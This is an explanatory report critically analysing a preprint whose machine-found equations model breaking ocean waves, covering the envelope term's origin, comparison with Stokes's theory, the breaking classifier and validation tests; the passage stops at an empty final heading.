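Researchers working on turbulence went further and showed that an equation they had found with AI could also be derived with pen and paper, according to UChicago News' *Scientists pair AI and human knowledge to tackle notoriously difficult physics question*. "The AI discovery guided our mathematics," said Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers. A derivation gives a reason to trust an equation beyond its fit to the data, but only the first term of the wave-breaking equation has been derived.

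### Where did the envelope come from?

The preprint's account of the search does not explain how B got into the equation. Tang and colleagues define it as

B = √(η² + η_H²)

where η_H is the Hilbert transform of the surface, which shifts every component of the wave by a quarter of a cycle. For a simple wave η = a cos θ, the transform is a sin θ. The squares of the two add up to a², so B equals the amplitude a at crests and troughs alike. In a wave group, B rises and falls smoothly with the height of the crests.

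DISCOVER could not have built this from the listed inputs and operations. Addition, multiplication and division cannot produce the square root. They also combine values at a single point, while the Hilbert transform at any point depends on the shape of the whole wave. Even DISCOVER's larger standard set of symbols, which includes powers, derivatives, sines and logarithms, has neither the square root nor the Hilbert transform. Tang and colleagues also do not list B as an input.

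The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated the envelope themselves and gave it to the program as an extra input. Tang's slides show the second term with "abs(B)", the absolute value of B, and label it "Envelope of η". An envelope is never negative, so taking its absolute value would change nothing. The notation makes sense if B stood for the complex number η + iη_H, whose absolute value is the envelope.

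With the envelope as an input, the earlier version of the equation is easy to find because it takes only seven symbols, + / η_x ω_p × B η_x. Regression would then give the first term a coefficient of about −9.8, which a physicist would recognise as −g, and the second about −1.6 (own working).

Alternatively, the program may have found something resembling the envelope, which the researchers then recognised. In a gentle wave, the vertical speed w is a quarter of a cycle out of step with η, so η² + (w/ω_p)² is close to B². DISCOVER could have built that expression from the listed inputs (own working). This explanation is less convincing because the equation contains B, and getting from B² to B takes a square root.

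In the slides, the equation is also credited to PySR, a different program that uses an evolutionary search. Tang and colleagues say in the preprint that they obtained the final equation with DISCOVER because it was more efficient for this problem. If both programs produced the same form independently, that would support the equation. The support would be much weaker if the researchers had used PySR's result to choose the inputs for DISCOVER. Tang and colleagues do not say in the preprint which happened. They refer readers to DISCOVER's public code repository for the analysis code, and the list of inputs for the final run would show whether B was one of them.

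If the researchers did supply B, the program still made an important selection. It kept the slope and the product of slope and envelope, and left out both water velocities. But the idea that the envelope might matter would have come from the researchers.

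## What does the equation say?

The breaking equation gives the rate at which the water level rises or falls at a point in the breaking region. It needs only the slope of the surface at that point, the height of the waves around it and the peak frequency of the wave group:

η_t = −(g/ω_p) η_x − (ω_p/π) B η_x + O(3)

Tang and colleagues write O(3) for the smaller terms they left out, each a product of three or more small quantities. They call the first term on the right the "wave propagation term" and the second the "dispersion correction term". This report calls the second the envelope term because it contains the envelope B.

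The table lists the symbols and their values for an example wave with a peak period of 1.2 seconds and an envelope of 83 millimetres. One of the wave groups in the Imperial College flume had this period and nominal amplitude.

| Symbol | Meaning | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| η_t | rate at which the level rises | m/s | to be calculated |
| η_x | slope of the surface in the direction of travel | none | −0.5 on the front of the wave |
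| g | acceleration due to gravity | m/s² | 9.81 |
| ω_p | peak frequency in radians per second | 1/s | 5.24 |
| B | envelope, the local height of the crests | m | 0.083 |

The units agree, because g/ω_p and ω_p B are both in metres per second, like η_t.

### A shape carried forward

Both terms contain the slope, so the equation can be written as

η_t = −c η_x, where c = g/ω_p + ω_p B/π

This equation describes a shape moving forward at speed c. If the surface keeps a fixed shape f and moves at a constant speed c, then η = f(x − ct). Its slope is f′, and the level at a fixed point changes at a rate of −c f′, or −c times the slope. In the breaking equation, c varies slightly because B is larger in the middle of a wave group than at its ends.

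For the example wave, g/ω_p is 1.87 metres per second. The envelope term, ω_p B/π, adds 0.14, or about 7 per cent, so the surface moves at 2.01 metres per second. Where the front of the wave has a slope of −0.5, the level rises at 1.0 metre per second. On the back, where the slope might be 0.2, it falls at 0.4 metres per second (own working).

The percentage depends only on the steepness. Dividing ω_p B/π by g/ω_p gives ω_p² B/(πg), and since ω_p²/g is the wavenumber in deep water, this equals the steepness divided by π. The example wave has a steepness of 0.23. A ten-second ocean wave of the same steepness has an envelope of 5.8 metres and a basic speed of 15.6 metres per second, and the envelope term again adds 7 per cent (own working). The equation therefore has the same form for laboratory and ocean waves, although that alone does not show that it is accurate for both.

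### Where the first term comes from

The propagation term follows from the standard theory of gentle waves. Take a single wave,

η = a cos(kx − ωt)

Its rate of change in time is aω sin(kx − ωt), and its slope is −ak sin(kx − ωt). Dividing one by the other gives

η_t = −(ω/k) η_x

In deep water ω² = gk, so ω/k = g/ω. Setting ω equal to the peak frequency gives −(g/ω_p) η_x.

In a gentle wave, the sideways term in the kinematic boundary condition is negligible, so η_t is nearly equal to the vertical water speed w. The propagation term is therefore an estimate of w from the slope of the surface. Tang and colleagues likewise describe it as an approximation to the leading term of the old formula.

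Their derivation also covers waves with sharpened crests. Such a wave is the sum of a main component and harmonics, which have two, three or more times its frequency and the same multiple of its wavenumber. The ratio of frequency to wavenumber is therefore the same for every harmonic, so they all travel at the same speed. But the derivation requires a narrow-band group, one whose main components all have nearly the same frequency. An independent wave with a frequency 20 per cent above the peak travels 17 per cent more slowly than the peak component (own working), but the equation gives it the same speed as everything else.

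For shallower water, Tang and colleagues multiply the propagation term by tanh(k_p d), where d is the depth and k_p the peak wavenumber. The factor is almost exactly 1 in the simulated tank. In the Imperial flume, filled to 0.7 metres, it is about 0.97 for the example wave. This reduces the speed by about 3 per cent, which is almost half the increase from the envelope term (own working).

### How much faster should a tall wave travel?

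The idea that tall waves travel faster than low ones is much older than the breaking equation. In the nineteenth century the physicist George Stokes worked out the effect for steady waves that do not break. To a good approximation, a deep-water wave of steepness ε obeys

ω² = gk(1 + ε²)

A wave therefore travels faster than a very low wave of the same length by a fraction ε²/2. For the example wave this is 2.7 per cent, while the breaking equation gives 7 per cent.

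Tang and colleagues, however, describe their term as comparing waves of the same frequency. At the same frequency, a tall wave is slightly longer than a low one, which raises its speed further. Stokes's increase then becomes about ε², twice the classical figure (own working).

| Steepness | Breaking equation (ε/π) | Stokes, same wavelength (ε²/2) | Stokes, same frequency (ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
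| 0.17 | 5.4% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.23 | 7.3% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.25 | 8.0% | 3.1% | 6.3% |

The breaking equation gives the larger increase in every row. For waves of the same frequency, Stokes's increase would equal it at a steepness of about 0.32 (own working), above the simulated groups' nominal range of 0.17 to 0.25.

The breaking equation also differs from Stokes's theory in how the extra speed depends on wave height. Doubling the height doubles the extra speed in the breaking equation but quadruples it in Stokes's theory. The theory uses the square because changing the sign of the amplitude a turns crests into troughs, which for a simple wave is the same as moving it along by half a wavelength. That cannot change the wave's speed, so the speed can depend on a² but not on a. This argument does not rule out a term proportional to the envelope, because the envelope is never negative. But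 no ordinary expansion for small waves would produce such a term, so the envelope term cannot be reached just by continuing the derivation that gave the propagation term (own working). The envelope term is best regarded as a fit to breaking waves.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference from Stokes probably arises because crests slow down shortly before they break, as several earlier studies had reported. Part of this slowing appears even in the simplest theory. When the components of a wave group meet, the short ones strongly influence where the combined crest lies because their crests are the most sharply curved. They are also the slowest, so the combined crest moves more slowly than the peak component. If the wavenumbers in the group have a standard deviation of 30 per cent around the peak, the difference is about 5 per cent at the moment the components meet (own working).

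The explanation does not fit the equation well. A slower crest needs a speed below g/ω_p, but the envelope term can only increase the speed. For the example wave, a 5 per cent slowing would give 1.78 metres per second, while the equation gives 2.01. The equation supports the explanation at most in that the extra speed grows less steeply with height than in Stokes's theory, although it starts from a higher level.

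The timing is also a difficulty, because crests slow down before they break, but DISCOVER was trained on points inside the breaking region. There the crest is throwing a jet of water forward, and the highest water surface includes the top of that jet. The tip of a jet moves faster than the crest behind it, so a recorded surface that follows the jet would seem to speed up. This could explain an increase in speed more naturally than the slowing does, but Tang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

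In most places in the slides, Tang gives the envelope term a minus sign and a coefficient of about 1.6, but the slides on the equation's physical meaning have a plus sign. With a plus sign, tall waves would be slower, at about 1.74 metres per second in the example (own working), and the explanation would make sense. In the preprint, the sign is minus throughout and taller waves travel faster, so the plus sign is probably a slip. Two of the 2023 slides also have a coefficient of 3.64 instead of 1.6, without explanation.

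### Water, height and energy

An equation for the surface should not create or destroy water. The propagation term keeps the volume of water exactly the same because it moves the whole surface at one speed.

The envelope term moves different parts of the group at different speeds, so it stretches some parts and squeezes others. For a two-dimensional wave, the area of water above the still level, minus the area missing below it, changes at the rate

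(ω_p/π) ∫ B_x η dx

where B_x is the slope of the envelope. In a narrow-band group, the envelope changes little over one wavelength while η swings from positive to negative, so the contributions of crests and troughs almost cancel. The equation therefore nearly conserves mass (own working), which agrees with a trial run by Tang and colleagues.

That result applies when the equation governs the whole surface. In the combined model it governs only a patch, and the amount of water leaving the patch must equal the amount arriving outside. In a gentle deep-water wave, the flow of water through a vertical line is (g/ω_p) η. The propagation term carries the surface forward at the same rate, so the two sides match. In the example, the envelope term adds about 7 per cent, with no matching flow outside the patch (own working). Some mismatch may be appropriate because the effective surface can enclose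 air, but the equation does not relate the mismatch to the amount of air.

More seriously, the equation carries every height on the surface forward unchanged, whatever the value of B, for as long as the surface stays smooth (own working). At the top of a crest, for example, the slope is zero, so both terms are zero and the level is momentarily steady. The crest moves forward but does not rise or fall. Under the kinematic boundary condition, a crest can rise or fall with the water in it, because the condition reduces to η_t = w at the top of the crest.

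Real breakers lose height because they lose energy. Eeltink, Branger and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear wave evolution with data-driven breaking*, call breaking the main way ocean waves lose the energy the wind gives them. The breaking equation has no term for this loss. A wave's potential energy depends on its surface alone and is proportional to the sum of η² along the wave. In a narrow-band group, the envelope term squeezes the front and stretches the back by amounts that cancel, so this sum stays constant (own working).

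DISCOVER could have included a loss of energy in the equation. Its inputs contained η itself, and a term such as −γη, with γ a positive number, would make the wave shrink steadily. But this term would be small even for a large loss. If a breaker loses 20 per cent of its energy in one period, its amplitude falls by about 11 per cent, and the damping term needed is less than 2 per cent of the largest value of η_t (own working). DISCOVER scored formulas on η_t at separate points, not on the height of the wave afterwards, and it penalised extra terms, so a loss that matters a great deal to an engineer could have had almost no effect on the score.

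The equation can also remove energy through a shock, a sudden step in the surface that forms when tall parts of a group travel faster than low parts and catch up with the water in front. Some models of shallow-water waves represent breaking this way, and energy disappears at the step without a separate damping term. Tang and colleagues note the resemblance and say their equation "automatically leads to a shock-type wave propagation".

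For a smooth group, the envelope term would take a long time to create such a step. If the example wave's envelope falls to 61 per cent of its peak one wavelength from the middle, the middle of the group would catch up with the front after about 22 periods (own working). Tang and colleagues say that a typical breaking event lasts less than two periods. A real breaker's envelope can change much more abruptly, so a step could form sooner. But over such a short time, the equation probably mainly preserves a steep front that is already there, because it has almost no dispersion to spread the front out.

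### The crests and the group move together

Another drawback of the lack of dispersion is that wave groups and their crests move at the same speed. In real deep water, a group travels at only half the speed of its crests, so new crests appear at the back of the group, grow as they move towards the middle, then shrink towards the front and disappear. The group's speed is the rate at which frequency changes with wavenumber. With ω² = gk, that rate is g/(2ω), while the crests move at g/ω.

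The breaking equation moves the crests and the group at the same speed. For the example wave, the group should travel at 0.94 metres per second, but the equation moves it at about 2 metres per second. Even without the envelope term, the group would get ahead of its true position by half a wavelength, or about 1.1 metres, in every period (own working).

The error also affects individual crests, because a crest that runs ahead of its group should shrink. With the same envelope as before, a crest that starts in the middle should have lost 12 per cent of its height after one period and 39 per cent after two, even without breaking. The equation leaves it at its full height (own working).

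These figures are large enough to rule out the equation as a general model of a wave group. To check numerical stability, Tang and colleagues ran the equation on a whole unbroken group for more than five periods. By the end, the group would have been at least two and a half wavelengths too far forward (own working). They intend the equation to be used only in the breaking region and for a short time. Elsewhere they use the kinematic boundary condition with simulated velocities. Those velocities contain the dispersion and energy loss that the equation lacks, so the combined model can get some of the missing behaviour from them.

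### Do the surface and the water come apart?

Tang and colleagues also conclude that the surface of a breaking wave decouples from the velocities of the water. They base this on the absence of u and w from the equation and on a comparison of where the surface is highest with where the water at the surface moves forward fastest.

In a gentle wave, water moves forward fastest at the top of the crest, where the slope is zero. The sideways term of the kinematic boundary condition, −u η_x, multiplies the forward speed u by the slope η_x, so it is zero where u is greatest, which keeps the term small.

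If the fastest water moves ahead of the crest, it reaches the front of the wave, where the slope is steep. If the height and the horizontal speed both follow cosine curves, and the speed peaks ahead of the height by an angle φ, the greatest value of −u η_x is 1 + sin φ times what it would be if the peaks coincided. A shift of 30 degrees, which is a twelfth of a wavelength or 19 centimetres for the example wave, increases that value by half (own working). A real breaker has a steeper front and a sharper peak in the speed, so the increase can be greater.

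The preprint illustrates this with three waves. Two come from potential-flow simulations that McAllister, one of the preprint's authors, had published earlier with other colleagues. In the first, which came close to breaking, the highest point of the surface and the fastest water were in nearly the same place. In the second, which was about to overturn, they had separated, and −u η_x had grown sharply near the crest. The third wave came from the team's own volume-of-fluid simulations. Tang and colleagues followed both through time in this wave and found that they separated only during breaking.

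The two kinds of simulation agree, and the potential-flow program follows the water surface directly, without ray casting or medians, so at least some of the separation is present in the real surface before it overturns. But three waves is a small sample. The earlier collection contains 149 wave groups and the team simulated another 45, but Tang and colleagues do not say in how many of them the peaks separated, or by how far.

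The slides present the separation under the heading "New findings in fluid mechanics". Some separation was already to be expected, because breaking begins roughly when water at the top moves faster than the crest. If that water is 10 per cent faster than a crest moving at 1.87 metres per second, it will be about 6 centimetres ahead after a quarter of a period (own working). Tang and colleagues note a "superficially similar" mismatch in acceleration in an earlier study by Nick Pizzo. Using the separation to explain why a formula without velocities works may be new.

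That explanation is incomplete because the kinematic boundary condition holds whether or not the two peaks coincide. It applies for any values of u and w, provided that surface water remains at the surface. When the peaks separate in a wave that has not yet overturned, −u η_x becomes larger, but the formula remains exact. The separation makes the surface harder to predict from a simplified theory in which height and speed rise and fall together, but it does not by itself make the surface independent of the water.

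The old formula fails only once the recorded surface stops following the same water, and at that point the definition of the surface matters a great deal. Keeping only the highest water and taking separate medians of height and speed could each move the peaks apart or exaggerate an existing separation. Tang and colleagues partly acknowledge this limit by calling the decoupling robust "within the proposed effective air-water boundary".

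The absence of u and w from the equation is weaker evidence than it may seem. The propagation term is a stand-in for w, because the slope of an orderly wave carries much the same information as the vertical speed of its water. A formula can leave out w for that reason alone. DISCOVER was also trained only on points where the usual combination of u and w had failed.

A direct check would be to add u and w back to the finished equation, each with its own coefficient, and see how much the predictions improve for waves outside the training data. If they hardly improved, the water's velocity would add little to what the surface's shape already provides. Repeating the check with another definition of the surface, such as the total depth of water at each position excluding air, would show whether the result comes from breaking waves themselves or from recording only their highest point. Tang and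 colleagues report neither check.

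## How does the model decide where a wave is breaking?

The model applies the breaking equation only where a second machine-found formula, the breaking classifier, exceeds 2.5. The classifier multiplies the slope of the surface by the rate at which the water's forward speed changes along the wave, then divides by the peak frequency. The model needs this test because neither surface equation works everywhere. The kinematic boundary condition fails where a crest overturns, and the breaking equation would move an unbroken wave group forward at twice its correct speed.

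### Labelling the breaking region

Before they could train a classifier, Tang and colleagues had to label points in the simulated waves as breaking or not breaking. They reused the 5 per cent test that had picked the training points for the breaking equation, rather than looking for foam or overhanging crests. A point counts as breaking if the η_t predicted by the kinematic boundary condition differs from the recorded η_t by more than 5 per cent of its largest value.

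In a smooth wave with a period of 1.2 seconds and an amplitude of 83 millimetres, η_t reaches about 0.43 metres per second, so the margin is about 2 centimetres per second. If the water's motion implies a rise of 0.30 metres per second, a point with a recorded rise of 0.31 is outside the breaking region, while one with a recorded rise of 0.40 is inside it (own working).

Tang and colleagues do not say where the maximum comes from, and the size of the margin depends on it. When the tip of a jet passes, the recorded level can jump by 20 centimetres. If that happens within a hundredth of a second, η_t is 20 metres per second, and 5 per cent of that is 1 metre per second, more than twice the largest value in the smooth wave. If the maximum is taken over the whole run, one such jump could shrink the breaking region to little more than the jumps themselves (own working).

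These labels are available only after a full simulation, because they depend on η_t, the quantity the model is meant to predict. The classifier has to produce nearly the same labels without using η_t.

### A formula search that answers yes or no

DISCOVER's developers designed it mainly to predict numbers, so the team used PySR for the classifier. PySR evolves formulas through mutation and recombination. A mutation changes one part of a formula. An example on Tang's slides changes 1.15y + 0.86 to 1.15y − 0.86. Recombination swaps parts between two formulas. For example, replacing the w in η_x × w with the whole of a second formula, u_x / f_p, gives η_x u_x / f_p, the expression in the finished classifier (own working).

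The team ran PySR with 1,000 populations of 33 formulas each, or 33,000 formulas at a time. Each formula could use addition, multiplication and division, and contain up to 20 symbols. Like DISCOVER, PySR penalises longer formulas.

To get a yes-or-no answer from a formula, the team changed how PySR scored it. A positive result now meant "breaking" and a negative one "not breaking". The score was a squared hinge loss:

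L = max(0, 1 − a)²

Here a is the formula's result multiplied by the correct label, which is normally +1 for breaking and −1 for not breaking. If a point is breaking, a result of 3 gives no loss because it is clearly on the correct side. A result of 0.4 is also on the correct side but too close to zero, so it gives a loss of 0.36. A result of −1 is wrong and gives a loss of 4. Ordinary squared error would also give the result of 3 a loss of 4, because it differs from the label by 2 (own working).

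Tang and colleagues do not say how many breaking and non-breaking points they used for training. The balance matters because breaking points are so rare in the full records that a formula that labelled every point "not breaking" would be right almost everywhere. A single snapshot of all 45 wave groups contains about 737,000 points, more than twice the roughly 300,000 breaking points from all moments combined (own working).

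### The classifier and what it measures

PySR produced the rule

η_x u_x / f_p > 2.5

where u_x is the rate at which the forward speed of the surface water changes along the wave. On the front of a crest, the surface slopes down and the water ahead is slower, so η_x and u_x are both negative and their product is positive. The units cancel, because u_x and f_p are both rates per second.

In a wave with a period of 1.2 seconds, f_p is 0.83 per second. Suppose the front has a slope of −1 (45 degrees) and the water's speed drops by 0.25 metres per second over the next 10 centimetres. Then u_x is −2.5 per second and the classifier gives 3.0, so the point counts as breaking. With a slope of −0.5 and the same drop in speed, it gives 1.5, so the point does not count. In a ten-second ocean wave with a slope of −1, a drop of 0.3 metres per second over a metre is enough to give 3.0 (own working).

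Tang and colleagues do not derive this rule from theory, but the product η_x u_x has a physical meaning. Taking the slope of both sides of the kinematic boundary condition shows how the surface steepens around a speck of water as it moves:

rate of change of slope = −u_x η_x + w_x

On the front of a crest, the first term makes a negative slope more negative, because faster water behind is catching up with slower water ahead. A classifier value of 2.5 means this effect alone would change the slope by 2.5 in one wave period, or from −0.5 to −0.75 in a tenth of a period. The rule therefore picks out places where the front is steepening quickly. The product is also positive on the back of a crest, where the same effect flattens the surface. A steep enough back would count as breaking even though it was not about to overturn, but breakers are usually much steeper in front (own working).

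### A slope limit close to Stokes's

Tang and colleagues also turned the classifier into a limit on slope, so that they could compare it with Stokes's theory of the steepest possible steady wave. In a gentle deep-water wave, the forward speed of the surface water is 2πf_p multiplied by the surface elevation, so u_x ≈ 2πf_p η_x. Putting this into the classifier gives

2π η_x² > 2.5, or |η_x| > √(2.5/2π) ≈ 0.63

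The crest of Stokes's steepest wave is a 120-degree corner, so each side falls away at 30 degrees, a slope of 0.58. The converted classifier's limit is about 32 degrees.

Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to using gentle-wave theory for a steep wave. That error has the right sign, since water speeds change more sharply near a steep crest than the theory predicts. If u_x were 19 per cent larger than the estimate, the two limits would match exactly. But u_x grows without limit towards the corner of Stokes's wave, so the error near the corner is much greater than 19 per cent. With the true speeds, the classifier would rise far above 2.5 there (own working). The near-match suggests that 2.5 is a sensible threshold, but Stokes's theory does not explain the number.

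### Other signs that a wave will break

No single limit on steepness predicts breaking well. Cao, Padilla and colleagues (2026), in *On the limiting geometry of unsteady breaking waves subject to co-flowing wind*, generated wave groups of increasing height in the Imperial College flume. A group with a nominal steepness of 0.21 broke at a peak period of 1.2 seconds, while a steeper group, at 0.25, did not break at 1.6 seconds (own calculation from the paper's amplitudes).

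The steepness of an individual crest does not reliably show whether it will break. In *On a unified breaking onset threshold for gravity waves* (2015), Barthelemy, Banner and colleagues simulated wave groups up to the start of overturning and measured steepness from the height and width of each crest. In one series, a crest with a steepness of 0.509 did not break, while a less steep one, at 0.466, did.

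Barthelemy and colleagues found that the ratio of the water's forward speed at the crest to the speed of the crest itself works much better. They arrived at it by asking how fast energy flows into the crest. If E is the energy in a small volume of water, p its pressure above that of the air and u its speed, energy flows at a rate of u(E + p). At the surface p is zero, so the flow divided by E is u. Dividing by the crest's speed, c, gives u/c, which compares the energy's speed with the crest's.

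No crest broke in the simulations while this ratio stayed below 0.85, and every crest that passed 0.86 went on to break. In one very close case, increasing the wavemaker's movement by about 0.01% raised the highest ratio from 0.831 to 0.869, and the wave broke. Crests passed the threshold up to a fifth of a wave period before breaking, which would be up to two seconds for a ten-second wave (own working).

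The threshold is lower than in the old rule of thumb, which says a wave breaks when its water moves faster than its crest. Crests also slow down as a group of waves comes together, to about 80 per cent of the speed that simple theory gives for the peak frequency. For the 1.2-second wave, the crest speed is about 1.50 metres per second instead of 1.87. Breaking then becomes inevitable once the water reaches about 1.28 metres per second (own working).

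Later tests gave similar values. *Wave breaking onset of two-dimensional deep-water wave groups* (2015) reported a threshold of 0.840 ± 0.016 for laboratory waves with and without wind. Saket and Peirson (2017), in *Wave breaking onset of two-dimensional wave groups in uniform intermediate depth water*, measured 0.835 in water as shallow as a fifth of a wavelength. Simulations of still shallower water in *A unified breaking onset criterion for surface gravity water waves* (2019) gave 0.85 to 0.88. These studies are not fully independent, since Peirson also co-wrote the paper by Barthelemy and colleagues, but they cover simulations, laboratory waves and a wide range of depths.

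The speed ratio is a single number for each crest that predicts whether the crest will break. It does not show how far the breaking region extends along the wave or when breaking ends, and the combined model needs this information at every point and time step. The breaking classifier does classify each point, but its training labels depend on the old formula having already failed, so the team did not train it to give early warning.

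Tang and colleagues cite the speed ratio but do not compare it with their classifier on the same waves. Gentle-wave theory allows a rough comparison. In that theory, a wave's steepest slope equals the water's greatest speed divided by the theoretical crest speed, so the classifier's slope limit of 0.63 corresponds to a speed ratio of 0.63. Barthelemy and colleagues' threshold is about 0.68 when measured against the theoretical crest speed instead of the slower real one. The two are fairly close, although gentle-wave theory is unreliable for waves this steep (own working).

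A limit based on slope alone may work less well in wind. Cao and colleagues found that waves broke only if the steepness of the crest's front was at least about 0.2. This figure describes the whole front face, so it is not comparable with a slope of 0.63 at one point. Among the waves that broke, the front was less steep in stronger wind because the crests leaned forward less. The researchers conclude that geometry alone cannot explain what triggers breaking.

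### The test on 149 wave groups

Tang and colleagues tested the classifier on waves from another program, using 149 wave groups that McAllister and others had simulated with potential-flow theory. The groups' peak periods of about 1.1 to 1.4 seconds (own calculation) were within the range of the training waves, but the groups had a different mix of wavelengths. Their nominal steepness ranged from 0.19 to 0.37, while that of the training waves went no higher than 0.25.

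The team plotted the highest classifier value that each wave group reached and marked whether the group broke. They report that the threshold separates the groups that broke from those that did not. They do not say how many groups broke, how many fell on the wrong side of the threshold or how close the nearest ones came to it.

The breaking groups are also a weak test. A crest that overturns must first develop a vertical front, where η_x and u_x both become infinite. If the simulation follows the wave to that moment, the wave's classifier value will pass 2.5, or any other threshold. The non-breaking groups are more informative, because the classifier is right about them only if their values stay below 2.5. If there were 50 of them and the classifier got every one right, its true error rate for such waves could still be as high as about 6 per cent (own working). A stricter test would stop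 each simulation some time before overturning, or use pairs of nearly identical waves, as Barthelemy and colleagues did.

Tang and colleagues also compared the region the classifier identified as breaking with the labelled breaking region in a volume-of-fluid simulation left out of the training data. The two regions had a similar shape in space and time. The team reports "consistent agreement" across the test data but gives no figure for how much the regions overlapped.

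### Joining the two equations

The combined model uses a weight, ε, to move between the kinematic boundary condition and the breaking equation:

η_t = (1 − ε)(−u η_x + w) + ε(−(g/ω_p) η_x − (ω_p/π) B η_x)

The model uses only the kinematic boundary condition where ε is 0, only the breaking equation where ε is 1, and a weighted average of the two in between. For example, if the boundary condition gives a rise of 0.8 metres per second, the breaking equation gives 1.0 and ε is 0.25, the result is 0.85 (own working). The model calculates this rate at every point and uses it to update the surface in time steps of 1/320 of a wave period.

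A yes-or-no switch could flip back and forth at the edge of the breaking region and make the calculation unstable. Tang and colleagues therefore smoothed the classifier's output into a number between 0 and 1. They also made the model use, at each point, the output for the current time step and those from three earlier steps, with the earlier outputs shifted forward by the distance the waves have travelled since. Wave components travel at different speeds (dispersion), so the model repeats the shift for each of the components that together hold 95 per cent of the wave group's potential energy.

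It then combines all these answers, r₁, r₂ and so on, as

ε = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

This works like the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. If any answer is 1, ε is 1. If two answers are 0.5 and the rest are 0, ε is 0.75 (own working).

The model should determine whether breaking has reached a point by using a position behind it, where the waves were earlier. The preprint's formula for this shifted position has a plus sign, which would put it ahead of the point instead. The written explanation describes breaking being carried forward, so the plus sign is probably a notation error (own working).

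The memory covers only three steps, which for the 1.2-second wave is about 11 milliseconds, in which the peak component travels about 2 centimetres. That is enough to stop the edge from flickering. But Tang and colleagues say that the kinematic boundary condition should apply only in places that breaking has never affected, and a breaking event can last for most of two periods. The memory no longer keeps the breaking equation switched on once the classifier has stayed below its threshold for more than three steps (own working).

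The change of equation can also change the speed of the surface. A crest with a period of 1.2 seconds that has slowed to 1.50 metres per second would enter a region where the breaking equation moves the surface at about 2.01 metres per second. In a tenth of a period, the surface in that region would gain about 6 centimetres on the rest of the wave (own working). Some of this gain may be realistic, since a jet moves ahead of its crest. Tang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the exact edges of the breaking region have "a minimal effect" on the simulated surface. This suggests that small classifier errors matter little.

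A more basic problem is that the classifier needs u_x, but the breaking equation gives only the surface elevation. The model takes all its water speeds from the volume-of-fluid simulation of the same wave, so the slow simulation has to run first. These speeds also belong to the simulated surface, so if the model's crest drifts a few centimetres from the simulated one, the model will combine the slope at one part of the wave with the water speed at another (own working).

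For the laboratory waves, the cameras recorded the shape of the water but not its speed, so the team used the estimate u_x ≈ 2πf_p η_x. This turns the classifier into the slope limit of 0.63, which can be applied without water speeds, but it relies on gentle-wave theory where that theory is least accurate. The estimate does not provide the speeds for the rest of the wave. Tang's slides show a possible way to get them by pairing the breaking equation with the standard pressure condition, which gives the rate at which u changes. That condition also contains the vertical speed w, so a self-contained model would still have to calculate w, including at the edge of the breaking region, where potential-flow theory is about to fail.

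## How well has the equation been tested?

Tang and colleagues compared the breaking equation with simulated waves they had kept out of the search, waves from a different program and waves filmed in a laboratory flume. They also ran the equation on its own to check that the calculation stayed stable. All four results were favourable, but the team reported no error figure for the comparisons with the other program and the flume.

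The two comparisons with simulations test how accurately the equation predicts η_t, the rate at which the surface rises or falls, at a particular moment. The flume comparison is closer to what an engineer would need, because it tests where the equation puts the surface after many small time steps.

### Simulated waves kept out of the search

Inside the breaking region, the breaking equation was over 45 per cent more accurate than the kinematic boundary condition. Tang and colleagues report this gain "for all the test cases", so 45 per cent may be the smallest gain in any one case, with a higher average. They do not say how many of the 45 wave groups they used as test cases or how they measured accuracy. The typical (root-mean-square) error fell by 45 per cent if that was their measure, but by only 26 per cent if they used the average squared error (own working).

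Tang's slides from November 2023 give a higher figure for an earlier version of the equation, a reduction of over 91 per cent in the squared error, or 70 per cent in the typical error (own working). The next slide reports a significant reduction on test data but gives no number, so the 91 per cent probably applies to waves the team used to fit the equation.

The equation has only two coefficients, too few to fit hundreds of thousands of data points individually. The greater risk came from choosing one formula out of 150,000, because some will match a given set of waves by luck. Test waves guard against this, provided nobody used them to choose among the best candidates. They cannot reveal errors in the simulations, because Basilisk produced both the training and test waves.

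The 45 per cent is also hard to interpret because the breaking region, by definition, includes only points where the kinematic boundary condition fails, whether or not the breaking equation fails there too.

Selecting points in this way can make one of two equally good formulas look better. Suppose two formulas have the same typical error, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If someone keeps only the points where the first formula's error is more than 1.3 times its typical size, which is about a fifth of them, the second formula will appear 45 per cent more accurate on those points (own working).

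This example exaggerates the problem, because the kinematic boundary condition fails where the recorded surface has stopped following the same water, not at random. A replacement that works better there is useful, but the selection makes the size of the gain unreliable. It would be fairer to define the region without using either formula's error, for example as the crest and the water just ahead of it, from the first overhang until the splashes die down.

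### Waves from another program

The second comparison used the potential-flow simulations that McAllister and others published in 2023, the same ones used to test the classifier. According to *Fold catastrophe in breaking waves* (2025), these simulations leave out surface tension, which Basilisk includes. Their mix of wavelengths came from measurements of wind-driven waves in the North Sea. Any agreement is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of Basilisk or of the bell-curve mix of wavelengths used in training.

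Tang and colleagues report that the breaking equation gave much more accurate values of η_t than the kinematic boundary condition did. They illustrate this with one wave at one moment, using the breaking classifier instead of the labelling rule to mark the breaking region. The classifier is a less direct way to select the region, although the team had trained it to find places where the kinematic boundary condition fails.

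The comparison stops when the falling jet touches the water ahead, because the potential-flow program cannot continue reliably after that. A jet that falls five centimetres lands after about a tenth of a second, or a twelfth of a period for a 1.2-second wave (own working). Since a breaking event can last most of two periods, the comparison covers only a small part of it and leaves out the splashing.

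The kinematic boundary condition's poor performance in these simulations is also puzzling. Until the jet lands, surface water remains at the surface, so the condition should be exact. Even in a record of only the highest water at each position, it should hold on top of the jet and on the open water in front, except at the jet's tip, where the recorded height drops suddenly (own working).

That drop could explain the result. Suppose the tip is 10 centimetres above the water in front and moves forward at 2.1 metres per second. If the recorded positions are 4 millimetres apart, the slope across the drop is −25, and the recorded level there rises at about 52 metres per second as the jet arrives. The water just in front may be moving at only 0.2 metres per second. If so, the sideways term of the kinematic boundary condition gives a rise of 5 metres per second. The breaking equation multiplies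 the same slope by a speed of about 2 metres per second and gives a rise of about 50 metres per second (own working).

The breaking equation would then be much more accurate at the drop because it moves the whole surface at roughly the speed of the wave. Almost any formula that did the same would have this advantage. Tang and colleagues do not describe how they calculated slopes and rates of change from the other program's moving points, so it is unclear how much of the difference arose this way. Plotting the errors by position, with the points next to the drop shown separately, would settle this.

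### Running the equation on its own

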